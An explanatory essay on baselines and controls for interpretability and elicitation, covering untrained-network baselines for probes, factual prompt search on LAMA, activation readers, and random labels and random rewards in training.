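The untrained network does much better than the constant answer. Li and colleagues find this unsurprising, since even random layers preserve some information about the moves. Adding a hidden layer to the probe cut the error on the trained network from 20.4% to 1.7% but barely changed it on the untrained one. If the more powerful probe had been working out the board by itself from the list of moves, we would expect it to have improved on both networks.

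The moves might still be harder for a probe to use in their random form, so Li and colleagues added a test that doesn't depend on the baseline. They altered the trained network's activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, and the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* uses a different method and also supports the claim that such networks learn the board.

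A probe's small lead over an untrained baseline is weak evidence that the trained network lacks the information being probed for. Li and colleagues' linear probe beat the untrained baseline by only about six points, and they concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. A linear probe then got up to 99.6% of squares right, so the network did represent the board linearly.

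Nanda and colleagues also report an untrained baseline that looks too low. Their linear probe on a random network got 34% to 37% of squares right, about the same as guessing among three answers. Choosing the most likely state of each square at each point in the game, without any network, got 61.8%. Li and colleagues got over 70% from their random network, so the low score seems more likely to come from a badly trained probe than from a lack of information in the activations. This matters little here because the trained network's 99.6% is far above either figure, but if the scores had been closer, a faulty baseline could have created the whole effect.

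### Autoencoders on random transformers

The problem also affects methods that learn without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers hope each direction corresponds to a concept the model uses. To check, they have a second language model describe the texts in which a direction is active and test how well the description predicts where else that direction is active.

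Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained such autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of the same models. In many settings the descriptions scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones, especially among the larger models. Scores fell to about chance only in another control, which gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared. This fits the explanation above, since a random network is useful only if "Rossi" has the same vector each time.

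The directions did differ. In the random models, they tended to respond to one word or a handful at every depth. In the trained models, they responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as expected for more abstract concepts. A direction that responds to a single word is easy to describe, so it can score highly without reflecting anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues claim only that these average scores can't show that autoencoders find something in trained models, not that autoencoders find nothing there.

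The study tested three versions of a "random" model. The first used Pythia's parameters from before training. The second replaced the trained parameters in each layer with random numbers that had the same mean and spread, and the third did the same but kept the trained embeddings. The second and third versions resembled the trained model more closely than the first did, perhaps because training changes the overall size of the parameters. Using only the first version would therefore have set an easier baseline to beat.

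Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the target models trained and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. On activations from Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3-8B, autoencoders with a part fixed at or near random values did almost as well as fully trained ones. For example, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 on descriptions, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.72. This control tests whether the procedure learned anything useful, whereas the untrained baseline tests whether the target model did. A procedure can fail this control even when the activations it reads contain a lot of learned information.

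### Control functions and gain

Pimentel and colleagues proposed another way to take something out of the activations. A control function c converts the activations R into a poorer version, c(R), that keeps only what the researcher considers trivial. They define the gain as the information about the label T that disappears in the conversion:

gain = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R))

Pimentel and colleagues use control functions that keep the word and discard its context. One probe receives BERT's activations for a word in a sentence, and the other receives a fixed vector for the word alone. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty is 3.61 bits. They estimate that 0.23 bits remain with BERT's activations and 0.39 bits with the word's fastText vector. The gain from BERT is 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty, so most of the information in BERT's activations about a word's part of speech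 is available from the word itself.

The estimated gain was negative in six of the eleven languages tested, including Turkish, where it was −0.13 bits. The true gain cannot be negative, because c(R) is computed from R and cannot contain information that R lacks. The probe on BERT must therefore have been further from optimal than the probe on fastText. Poor probes can distort this comparison just as they can distort an untrained baseline.

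### Why information alone cannot show knowledge

The rule that makes a negative gain impossible is the data-processing inequality. It holds that no calculation on some data can add information about anything else:

I(T;R) ≥ I(T;c(R)) for any function c

Pimentel and colleagues use this rule to argue that activations contain exactly as much information as the sentence that produced them. The model calculates the activations R from the sentence S, so I(T;S) ≥ I(T;R). If every sentence produces different activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from its activations. The sentence is then also a function of the activations, so I(T;R) ≥ I(T;S), and the two quantities must be equal. The assumption that no two sentences produce the same activations is mild if one ignores rounding.

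The argument applies equally to a random network, so in these terms the gain from training is zero.

If 20% of people were born in one city and the rest were spread evenly over nine others, the uncertainty about a person's birthplace is about 3.26 bits. A name that identifies one person removes all of that uncertainty, even if the name is encrypted. This is because Shannon information, which these formulas measure, assumes a reader who can carry out any decoding, including one equivalent to looking each person up in a complete register of births.

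The researcher's probe has no such register. It was trained on 800 people and tested on 200 others, so the difference between 62% and 24% reflects how easily a probe of this kind, with this much data, can extract birthplaces from the two sets of activations. That is closer to what she wants to know, but her result depends on the probe and the data as well as on the target model.

Conditional probing builds this limit into the measure. The researcher chooses a type of probe and trains it twice, first on a baseline alone and then on the baseline and the target model's activations together. The improvement measures how much information the activations add that this type of probe can use. Pimentel and colleagues prove that their gain equals I(T;R | c(R)), the information R adds about T once c(R) is known, so with perfect probes, conditional probing and the old subtraction give the same result.

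For real probes, subtracting the untrained model's score can give a different result from training one probe on both sets of activations. Suppose the untrained activations make surnames easy to read, while the trained ones blur the surnames but reveal the birthplaces of well-known people. Separate probes on the two sets could get the same number of people right, so subtraction would give zero even though the trained activations supplied answers that the untrained ones couldn't. A probe with both sets would get more right than either. Zhang and Bowman found that training made neighbouring words harder to recover, which suggests that such cases are realistic. A probe with both sets can also learn to ignore whatever doesn't help, so negative results should be rarer.

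### What a score of 24% leaves open

Her untrained baseline got 48 of the 200 people right, and always naming the largest city would have got about 40. A difference of eight could easily be luck, so she should repeat the test with several random networks. The target model's lead, at 124 people, is far too large to be luck.

But the two networks differ in much more than what they know about birthplaces. The target model may have learned that Italian-sounding names tend to go with Italian cities, which the random network can't have learned. Beating the baseline by 38 points shows that training put something useful into the activations, but that could be general knowledge about names. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising only the layers above them, as Heap and colleagues did in one version, would narrow the difference a little but still leave a network that can't process language.

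The baseline may also be too low because an elicitation method can work poorly on a random network. When Li, Cotterell and Sachan replaced GPT-2 with the untrained copy, the score of their trained prefix on real tags fell by 81 points, while the score of their probe with a hidden layer fell by only 46. The extra 35 points can't come from anything more that GPT-2 had learned, only from the prefix being less able to use a random network. Prompts that researchers optimise on a random BERT for comparison may have the same problem.

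She can reduce this problem by tuning the probe separately for the untrained network, as carefully as she did for the target model, and by checking that it at least matches a look-up table on names it has seen. But tuning the probe won't enable the untrained network to recognize Italian surnames. To control for that, she would need a comparison model that had learned everything the target model had except where these people were born.

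## Could the answer have been guessed without the model's knowledge?

Training a model that had learned everything except these birthplaces would take a lot of compute, so the researcher first tries something simpler. She trains a simple classifier on the names and cities of her 800 people, without any activations from the target model. The classifier guesses the cities of the other 200 from their names and gets 62 right, or 31%. This guessing baseline beats both always guessing the largest city (20%) and the probe on the untrained network (24%), and it is half of the 62% that her probe scored on the target model.

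The first researchers to test BERT on facts presented its score with hand-written prompts as a lower bound on the facts stored in BERT. Later work searched for better prompts to raise the bound, but a higher score raises it only if the search itself doesn't supply answers. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, measured how many answers the training facts used in the search could supply.

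### What the training facts give away

The benchmark, called LAMA, has up to 1,000 facts for each of 41 relations, such as place of birth or manufacturer. For each relation, Zhong and colleagues fitted two guessers to the separate training facts, without using BERT. The first, called the class prior, always gives the relation's most common answer in the training facts. It gets 17.3% of the test facts right, because a single answer dominates some relations. For example, 60% of the people in the native language relation are French speakers, and 72% of the places in the continent relation are in Antarctica.

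The second guesser, a Naive Bayes classifier, also looks at the words in the subject's name. For a birthplace, it gives each city a score and picks the highest:

score(city) = P(city) × P(first word | city) × P(second word | city) × …

P(city) is the city's share of the training facts, and P(word | city) is how common the word is in the names of people from that city. Suppose that 160 of the 800 people come from Florence, four of them called Rossi, and that 71 come from Siena, twelve of them called Rossi. Using surnames alone, Florence scores 0.2 × 4/160 = 0.005 and Siena scores 0.089 × 12/71 = 0.015. The classifier therefore sends a new Rossi to Siena, although Florence is more than twice as common. (Zhong and colleagues also add one to every count, so that a word the classifier has never seen with some answer doesn't rule that answer out.)

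Naive Bayes gets 24.6% of the test facts right on average, but its accuracy varies widely by relation. For capitals it scores 0.3%, since knowing one country's capital doesn't help predict another's. For the "member of" relation, it scores 59.6%, against 2.2% for the class prior, largely because of the football associations that belong to FIFA. For manufacturers, it scores 62.0%, against 8.9% for the class prior. A product's name often includes its manufacturer, as in "Chevrolet Impala", and the classifier can learn the connection from a few other Chevrolets in the training facts.

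### Prompts that learned to guess

A prompt search might still be unable to exploit these patterns, so Zhong and colleagues tested three methods. Their own method, OptiPrompt, adjusts free vectors around the subject's name. AutoPrompt searches for a string of ordinary words or word pieces. LPAQA collects natural phrasings and keeps those that do best on the training facts.

"Factual Probing Is [MASK]" tests OptiPrompt and AutoPrompt on two altered versions of BERT. One has random parameters throughout, like the untrained baselines for probes. The other keeps its trained upper layers but has random embeddings, so it has lost the information its embeddings stored about individual words. Neither should be able to recall that Dante was born in Florence, so correct answers must come from the facts used to train the prompts or from luck.

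OptiPrompt still found prompts that worked with the random model. On a slightly reduced test set, it got 19.9% of facts right with that model and 50.8% with the real BERT. Almost all its successes with the random model came from producing a relation's most common answer. With random embeddings, it also used names, and its score on the "member of" relation rose from 2.2% to 45.8%.

AutoPrompt scored 0% on the random model, but that is weak evidence that it can't learn from its training facts or that everything it gets out of the real BERT is BERT's own knowledge. On the real BERT, its prompts produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time for six relations. For the positions people have held, its search found "explorers voting municipal → consecrated", and BERT then answered "bishop" for every person in the test set. The search can find such a prompt only if some words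 already lead the network to "bishop", and no words do that in a random network.

The table compares scores for five relations, in per cent. The last column is for a BERT that Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned on the training facts, starting from random parameters. This model is better at guessing than a random model with a prompt.

| Relation | Hand-written prompt | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt | Fine-tuned random BERT |
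|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre | 0.8 | 55.3 | 63.6 | 55.4 |
| Position played | 0.5 | 41.7 | 44.0 | 41.7 |
| Manufacturer | 85.5 | 87.5 | 87.3 | 70.2 |
| Country of citizenship | 0.0 | 45.8 | 47.1 | 10.1 |
| Place of birth | 21.1 | 19.5 | 20.6 | 6.4 |

With AutoPrompt's prompt for genre, the model answers "jazz" nearly every time. Because 55.4% of the test subjects have that genre, AutoPrompt appears to have recovered hundreds of facts that the hand-written prompt missed. The same happens with position played, where the model's repeated answer is "midfielder".

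For citizenship, the hand-written prompt asks BERT to fill the gap in a sentence such as "Jens Evensen is … citizen", and BERT answers "Danish", but the benchmark's answers are names of countries. Training examples can teach a prompt to ask for a country without teaching it who comes from where. Guessing reaches only about 10% on this relation, so most of the rise to 47.1% probably comes from BERT's own knowledge.

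On birthplaces, the optimised prompts do no better than the hand-written one.

Even a weak search can pick up a pattern. For one relation, LPAQA's prompt, "has the position of a", differs from the hand-written prompt only by the word "a". With LPAQA's prompt, BERT answers "bishop" 50.9% of the time instead of 9.5%. The correct answer is "bishop" 27.3% of the time.

Patterns from the training facts can also hide a model's knowledge. With LPAQA's prompt, BERT correctly places the Welsh mountain Snowdon in Europe. With AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt, it places Snowdon in Antarctica, the most common continent in the training facts. So a wrong answer from an optimised prompt isn't good evidence that the fact is missing from the model.

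### Easy facts and hard facts

Subtracting the guesser's score from OptiPrompt's (48.6 − 24.6 = 24.0%) underestimates what BERT contributes, since BERT gets 31.1% with hand-written prompts that nobody tuned on the training facts. The subtraction treats every guessable fact as one that BERT doesn't know, but BERT may well know some of them, such as who makes the Chevrolet Impala.

Zhong and colleagues instead divided the test facts into easy ones, which at least one of three guessers got right, and hard ones, which all three got wrong. The guessers were Naive Bayes, the fine-tuned random BERT, and a fine-tuned BERT with random embeddings. The scores below are percentages, averaged over relations.

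| Test facts | Hand-written prompt | LPAQA | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (10,546) | 41.5 | 47.0 | 68.2 | 75.6 |
| Hard (23,493) | 24.3 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 33.0 |
| All (34,039) | 31.1 | 34.1 | 42.2 | 48.6 |

AutoPrompt beats the hand-written prompts by 26.7 points on the easy facts but by only 2.4 on the hard ones, so most of its apparent progress was on facts that a guesser could have supplied. OptiPrompt gains 34.1 points on the easy facts and 8.7 on the hard ones. Zhong and colleagues conclude that OptiPrompt is better than AutoPrompt both at learning from training data and at getting facts out of BERT. The conclusion about getting facts out of BERT depends on the hard facts being hard to guess.

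They acknowledge that some hard facts may be predictable in ways their three guessers missed. In their own results, AutoPrompt answers "bishop" for everyone in the "position held" relation, which is right for about ten of that relation's 471 hard facts (2.1%). Those facts count as hard only because all three guessers gave other answers.

The easy group has the opposite problem, since BERT may also store a fact that could be guessed. With the hand-written prompts and no tuning, BERT gets 94.7% of the easy manufacturer facts right. Throwing out the easy facts would make the test stricter but also discard much of the knowledge stored in BERT.

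Removing guessable questions in advance can leave other ways to guess. In 2019, Poerner and colleagues published a version of LAMA without the questions in which the subject's name helps, but some answers remained much more common than others. Zhong and colleagues report that always giving a relation's most common answer scores 23.8% on this version, while the hand-written prompts score 21.8%. OptiPrompt scores 38.4%, so it gets some facts right that neither the subject's name nor the most common answer would supply.

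The controls are also weak evidence for comparing models. With OptiPrompt, the larger version of BERT scores 52.7% and the smaller 50.8%, but when both are random the larger scores slightly lower, at 19.3% against 19.9%. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger model may store 1% or 2% more of the facts. But the larger model could be better at exploiting patterns once trained, even if it has no advantage when random. Trained and random models can behave very differently, as AutoPrompt's score of zero on the random model shows.

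### Which of the 124 could she have guessed?

The researcher can divide her own 200 people in the same way. Her name classifier was right about 62 of them (31%) and wrong about 138. Suppose her probe on the target model is right about 50 of the first group and 74 of the second, which adds up to the 124 correct answers she already had. The name classifier can't explain those 74 correct answers, because it was wrong about all of those people, though another guesser might.

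The hard group consists of the people her classifier got wrong, so almost any other classifier will get some of them right, even one with no more information than hers. She should train several classifiers on the names, perhaps one on first names and another on surname endings, and count a person as hard only if all of them fail. If a new classifier gets 15 of the 138 right, a comparable number of the probe's 74 correct answers could also be guesses. The 50 easy cases remain undecided, because the target model may have stored those birthplaces too.

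The name classifier's 31% is well below the 50% supposed earlier for a probe trained on cities shuffled among people who share a surname. The probe could do better because it still had the target model's activations. These could contain what the model had learned elsewhere about Italian surnames, which 800 examples would teach only roughly, and they could reveal the true birthplace of anyone whose surname is unique. The name classifier measures only what the procedure's own training data can supply, so a probe that beats it may still be using the target model's general knowledge of names.

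### Readers with knowledge of their own

The researcher might replace her probe with a second language model that reads the activations and answers in words. This model can guess far better than Naive Bayes because it was itself trained on a large body of text. It may have learned where a well-known person was born, and it can guess that someone called Rossi is Italian. The obvious baseline is to give the second model the same questions without the activations.

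In the study that invented people with favourite foods, Li and colleagues also ran this baseline on real facts, such as which currency a country uses or which company makes a product. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as both target model and reader. One method, Latent Interpretation Tuning, trains the reader on questions and answers about activations. Another, Patchscopes, puts a single activation from the target model into the reader without any training. For the baseline, they gave Llama the target model's input text and the question, but no activations.

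Averaged over six sets of facts, the trained reader got 64% right and Patchscopes 38%. Llama without activations also got 64%. With Ministral, a model from Mistral, the trained reader got 61%, Patchscopes 27%, and the model without activations 68%. The test therefore can't show that a reader got anything from the activations beyond what it could get from the text. It also doesn't rule out that the reader used the activations, because the target and reader were copies of one model and had the same knowledge.

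Li and colleagues then showed one way a reader could succeed without finding any stored fact. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations and gave this reconstruction to an ordinary Llama. On four of the six sets, Llama did at least as well from the reconstructed text as the trained reader did from the activations. A reader could do something similar internally, recovering the words "United States" from the activations and supplying "dollar" itself. Later work calls this text inversion.

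### Invented people with shuffled lives

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the target model on biographies and interviews of 72 invented people. They made three versions of this data. In the first, the details fit the names, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The second shuffles the details among the people, so Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. In the third, the names and details are made-up words.

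In the first version, the trained reader gave the right country for 72% of the people. Llama without activations got 36% right from the names alone. With shuffled details, the reader's score fell to 3%. Li and colleagues found that 94% of its answers for the shuffled target model matched the original countries. The target model had learned that Aziz was French, but the reader's answer, based on his name, was Pakistan.

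Patchscopes scored higher on the shuffled people, with 24% of sports and 27% of board games right, but it produces one answer for each layer of the reader and is marked correct if any of them is right. Li and colleagues gave a Llama without activations the same number of attempts, and it got 19% of each right. Most of the apparent success came from many tries at a short list of popular sports and games, so a guessing baseline needs as many attempts as the method it is compared with.

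With the made-up words, both methods scored 0% on everything. The facts were in the target model, which named 86% of the countries itself when asked to complete a sentence. A reader's failure to recover a fact is therefore poor evidence that the target model lacks it. This version is also a hard test, because the reader has to produce a word like "Veloria", which it has never seen.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) replied by training readers on a much wider mixture of tasks. They rebuilt the test with 100 invented people and shuffled details. They trained each reader only on activations from the original model, then gave it activations from a copy that had learned about the people. The input was "My name is" followed by a name, so neither the text nor the reader's training contained the answer.

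The open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, got about 14% of the details right, compared with about 5% for readers without that training. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but the amount of training made no clear difference for it. The untrained readers also received the activations, so their 5% doesn't measure how well a reader could guess without them. A better comparison would give the trained reader activations from the model before it learned about these people. Still, Karvonen and colleagues note that a given detail often belonged to only three to five of the 100 people. Giving the same answer for everyone would then be right about 3% to 5% of the time, so guessing is unlikely to explain the 14%.

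They advise against treating 14% as the share of facts present in the activations. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open questions about these people correctly but did little better than chance when asked the same things as yes-or-no questions, which suggests that their knowledge is fragile. A linear probe in the earlier study scored only about 25% on a related dataset.

### How strong should the text-only baseline be?

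Researchers now routinely worry about text inversion. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) try to avoid it by training on questions that are hard to answer from the preceding text. They also found that comparing an activation reader with a text-only model can understate how much the reader can learn from activations. They asked the original reader from Karvonen and colleagues why a model was about to change course in its reasoning. Its answers scored 1.26 out of 5 when it was given only the last activation and 2.10 when it was given the last fifty. The second score was higher than that of a model given the full text, but the first score alone would have suggested that activations were of little use.

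A text-only baseline can also be too weak. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) study networks that learn to describe an activation well enough for another network to reconstruct it. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself. This suggests that Qwen represents more about a writer than it can report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model, did much better from the text alone than Qwen did with either the text or the descriptions. The text therefore contained the clues, and how much the activations seem to add depends on which model is used for the text-only baseline.

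Denamganaï (2026) states the general rule in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that a reader of activations can beat a reader of the text only on questions that the text doesn't settle. Models trained to hide a word may not provide such questions if they also give hints about it. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), readers with no training on such models named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions, but the models' task was to give hints, so a reader that recovered them could have guessed "moon". Testing a text-only reader on the same hints would show how often the word can be guessed that way.

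Denamganaï also tested how much detail the descriptions capture, using the network that reconstructs activations to compare them. The right description ranked higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the rival differed by a single false claim, the right one ranked higher only 60.2% of the time (standard error 6.7 points, chance 50%). The false claims were about the conversation, and should be easier to detect than false claims about stored facts. A city of birth is also a single claim, and a description could make clear that the activations are about Marco Rossi while the reader fills in the city.

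Li and colleagues suggest finding questions that the target model and the reader answer differently, then checking whether the activations change the reader's answer. The researcher could ask both models about her 200 people by name and keep the people for whom they give different cities. If the reader switches to the target model's city once it receives the activations, its own knowledge is an unlikely source of the new answer. Cases where the target model is wrong are the most useful. If the reader correctly answers Pisa for Marco Rossi without the activations but Siena with them, it probably got Siena from the activations.

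## What follows when training on random labels also works?

A guessing baseline shows how much the correct answers in a procedure's training data could have contributed. The researcher can also replace those answers with random ones and see whether the procedure still works. She writes a prompt that lists sixteen of her training names, each followed by a random one of the ten cities, then adds a held-out person's name and lets the target model fill in the city.

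Suppose the model gets 35% of the held-out birthplaces right with no examples, 60% after sixteen examples with true cities, and 55% after sixteen with random cities. The examples with random cities raise accuracy by 20 points, compared with 25 for those with true cities, even though they give the model no information about where anyone was born.

Hewitt and Liang also use random labels in their control tasks, but they score a probe on how well it reproduces those labels. Here the researcher scores the model's answers against the true birthplaces.

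### Why random labels can't teach the answers

The researcher drew each city with probabilities that didn't depend on anyone's real birthplace. In symbols, I(L;Y | X) = 0, where L is the label, Y is the true answer and X is the name. So the prompt can't have produced the extra 20 points by supplying true birthplaces or a real pattern linking surnames to cities.

The model can still learn from the examples that the answer should be a city rather than a country or a whole sentence, which cities are possible, and that the questions are about people. Some of this can raise the score without any knowledge of the people. For instance, if she draws the cities in proportion to their real frequencies, the model can learn which one is the most common, so she should draw all ten equally often. A model that has seen the ten possible cities will also guess better than one that hasn't, so a fairer starting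 point than 35% is the model's score when she lists the ten cities in the question but gives no examples.

Even a gain over that score could come from the model's general knowledge of surnames rather than from stored birthplaces.

### Random labels in prompts

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, ran this experiment on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, such as whether a text is hate speech. They put sixteen examples in each prompt and tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, each in two ways. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered nearly all of their scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Even without examples, the models had to choose from the same fixed set of labels, so the examples did more than rule out impossible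 answers.

Other changes to the prompt hurt performance more. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered most scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label directly. The examples seem to have worked largely by showing the model what kind of text and answer to expect.

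In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023), Pan, Gao and colleagues argue that this holds mainly for smaller models and short prompts. They separate task recognition, in which a model uses the examples to identify a familiar task, from task learning, in which it learns a new link between inputs and labels. Random labels allow only recognition. To test learning, they removed the task description and replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, so that "0" might stand for a negative review in one prompt and a positive one in the next.

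With random labels, accuracy was above chance even for models of 350 million parameters, but it hardly rose with larger models or more examples. With arbitrary numbers as labels, accuracy rose steeply with both, and the largest models given 32 examples scored much higher than they did with random labels. The gap between correct and random labels therefore grows as models get larger.

Even so, large models may not be learning the answers themselves from a prompt. A model that can already tell good reviews from bad ones only needs to learn which number stands for which, and Pan and colleagues concede that what they call task learning may be an advanced form of recognition. A model's response to random labels may also change during its original training for reasons unrelated to the facts it stores, since Wang, Tang and colleagues found that recognition and task learning compete during that training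 (*Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, 2024).

### Doing without correct labels altogether

If random labels work nearly as well as correct ones, a researcher might get answers out of a model without having any correct labels. Wen and colleagues had proposed an elaborate algorithm for this, internal coherence maximization, which looks for a set of labels that the model finds consistent and easy to predict from one another. In January 2026 Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, tested how much of its success simpler methods could reproduce. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 models as base models, meaning models without the later training that teaches them to follow instructions. The score they report is the share of a gap:

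gap recovered = (score with the method − score with no examples) / (score with correct labels − score with no examples)

In the birthplace example this is 20/25, or 80%. Prompts with random labels recovered 53% to 93%, but the results varied by dataset.

| Dataset | What the model had to judge | Effect of random labels in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Whether a solution to a school maths problem is correct | About 10 points better than no examples, reaching 61%, against 68% with correct labels |
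| Alpaca | Which of two responses people preferred | Within a point of correct labels after a single example |
| TruthfulQA | Whether an answer to a question that people often get wrong is true | About 13 points better than no examples |
| Gender | Which of two blog posts a man wrote | Clearly worse than no examples |

The range of 53% to 93% can't include Gender, where the share recovered with random labels was negative. On GSM8K, the model scored about 51% with no examples, when guessing would give 50%. It could evidently judge some of the solutions but didn't do so until it had seen a few examples, and whether the first examples had the right labels made little difference.

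Shrivastava and colleagues also fine-tuned models, using the models' own answers rather than the random labels directly. They had the model label a batch of training questions using a prompt with random labels, fine-tuned it on those answers, and repeated this with the next batch. This recovered 62% to 96% of the gap between the untuned model and one fine-tuned on correct labels. Fine-tuning directly on random cities would be a much harsher test, because it would push the model towards those cities and away from the right ones, whereas a model can ignore bad examples in a prompt.

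Two additions brought the results closer to those with correct labels. Bootstrapping uses the model's answers from one round as the examples for the next. A consistency rule stops the model from contradicting itself, for instance by accepting two different answers to one maths problem. Together they recovered 83% to 100% of the gap with prompts and 91% to 99% with fine-tuning. The TruthfulQA figures are less reliable, because the consistency rule there used the correct labels to decide which answers had to agree. If the model was sure about one answer, the rule could determine the others. Shrivastava and colleagues point out this leak and kept the rule to compare their results with the earlier ones.

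These results are for about 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000, fine-tuning on correct labels gained roughly another 10 points on GSM8K and Alpaca, while the methods without correct labels gained less, usually nothing, and some fell to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues think the larger runs probably taught the models something new. That seems likely for GSM8K, because the task is clear after a few examples. On Alpaca, the extra labels may also have shown more precisely what the human raters liked.

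The paper describes its conditions as idealised. About half the labels were true, every question had an objective answer, and no misleading feature stood out more than the truth. It reports that the methods do significantly worse in realistic settings, where a model might settle on a common but false human belief.

A model trained on random labels can also learn from the rest of an example. Each GSM8K example contains a worked solution, which might teach the model some arithmetic whatever the label is. Two or four examples are unlikely to teach it much, but fine-tuning on thousands might.

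### Random rewards

Reinforcement learning provides a more surprising version of the result. In the usual setup, a model writes several answers to a maths problem, a program rewards the correct ones, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct rewards with increasingly useless ones. They trained Alibaba's maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of them.

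| What the training rewarded | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer out of 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| Each answer with a probability of 50%, whatever it was | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Only the random reward carries no information about the answer. The most common answer is often right, and Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong ones were close to right, so that rewarding them still favoured mostly sound reasoning.

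The same rewards did little for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models or for Llama models, and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to habits the models acquired in their original training. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code, and it was right far more often when it did so. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in up to 95.6% of its answers. Making it begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without further training, but the same opening cut the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same team, reports an irrelevant prompt that beat Qwen's default prompt by 19.4 points, almost as much as random rewards had gained.

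Why random rewards push a model in any direction is less obvious, since rewards and penalties should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule that limits how far one round of training can change a word's probability. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a 20% limit. A word with probability 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the limit never holds it down. The word can still fall below its lower limit of 0.68, where training pushes it back up. Words that were already likely therefore tend to become likelier, as do the habits they belong to. Without clipping, scores rose or fell by chance from run to run.

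### When the model had seen the test

Wu and colleagues instead attribute the effect of random rewards to contamination, the presence of test problems in a model's training data. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct final answer in 53.6%. Llama3.1-8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0.0% and 2.0%. MATH-500 was almost certainly in Qwen's training data.

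They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards improved its performance steadily, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding errors quickly ruined it. Similarly, in the earlier results from Shao and colleagues, random rewards raised Qwen's score by 10.2 points on the AIME 2024 competition. On AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended, the rewards other than the correct one changed its score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

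This doesn't affect the argument that random rewards can't teach answers. But at least part of what the training found in Qwen was stored answers to the test rather than an ability to do mathematics, so anyone who wants to know how well Qwen reasons should discount the gain on MATH-500. The researcher with the birthplaces, however, is looking for stored answers. She would have the opposite problem if her model worked out a birthplace from a surname, since that would be a skill rather than a stored fact.

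I don't think the arithmetic experiment shows that contamination explains the whole effect, as Wu and colleagues come close to claiming. Their problems required long decimal answers and differed from MATH-500 in many ways besides being new. Qwen also stayed accurate when Shao and colleagues changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it couldn't have done just by recalling final answers. Clipping would strengthen any behaviour that was already likely, whether a memorised solution or a habit of writing code.

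Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced Qwen's gains to a few middle layers that trigger the retrieval of memorised solutions. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its own training data was uncontaminated. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the dispute, that paper also found gains in other model families and treated the clipping effect as too small to matter. The review attributes the continuing disagreement to the studies' different prompts, models and clipping.

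### Random rewards as a test of the model

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) turn the effect into an elicitation procedure in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They prove that a reward drawn independently of the question, the answer and the earlier training carries no information about whether the answer is correct. The proof also assumes that nobody uses the correct answers to steer or stop the training. They applied random and correct rewards to successive checkpoints (saved versions) of one OLMo model and tested each on newly generated arithmetic problems.

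Correct and random rewards each raised an early checkpoint's score by half a point or less. A checkpoint from the end of the main training started at 2.5% and gained 79.5 points from correct rewards, but only 4.3 from random ones. Soon afterwards, when the developers had begun training the model on selected, task-focused data, it started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards. Memorized answers can't easily explain this gain, because the problems were new.

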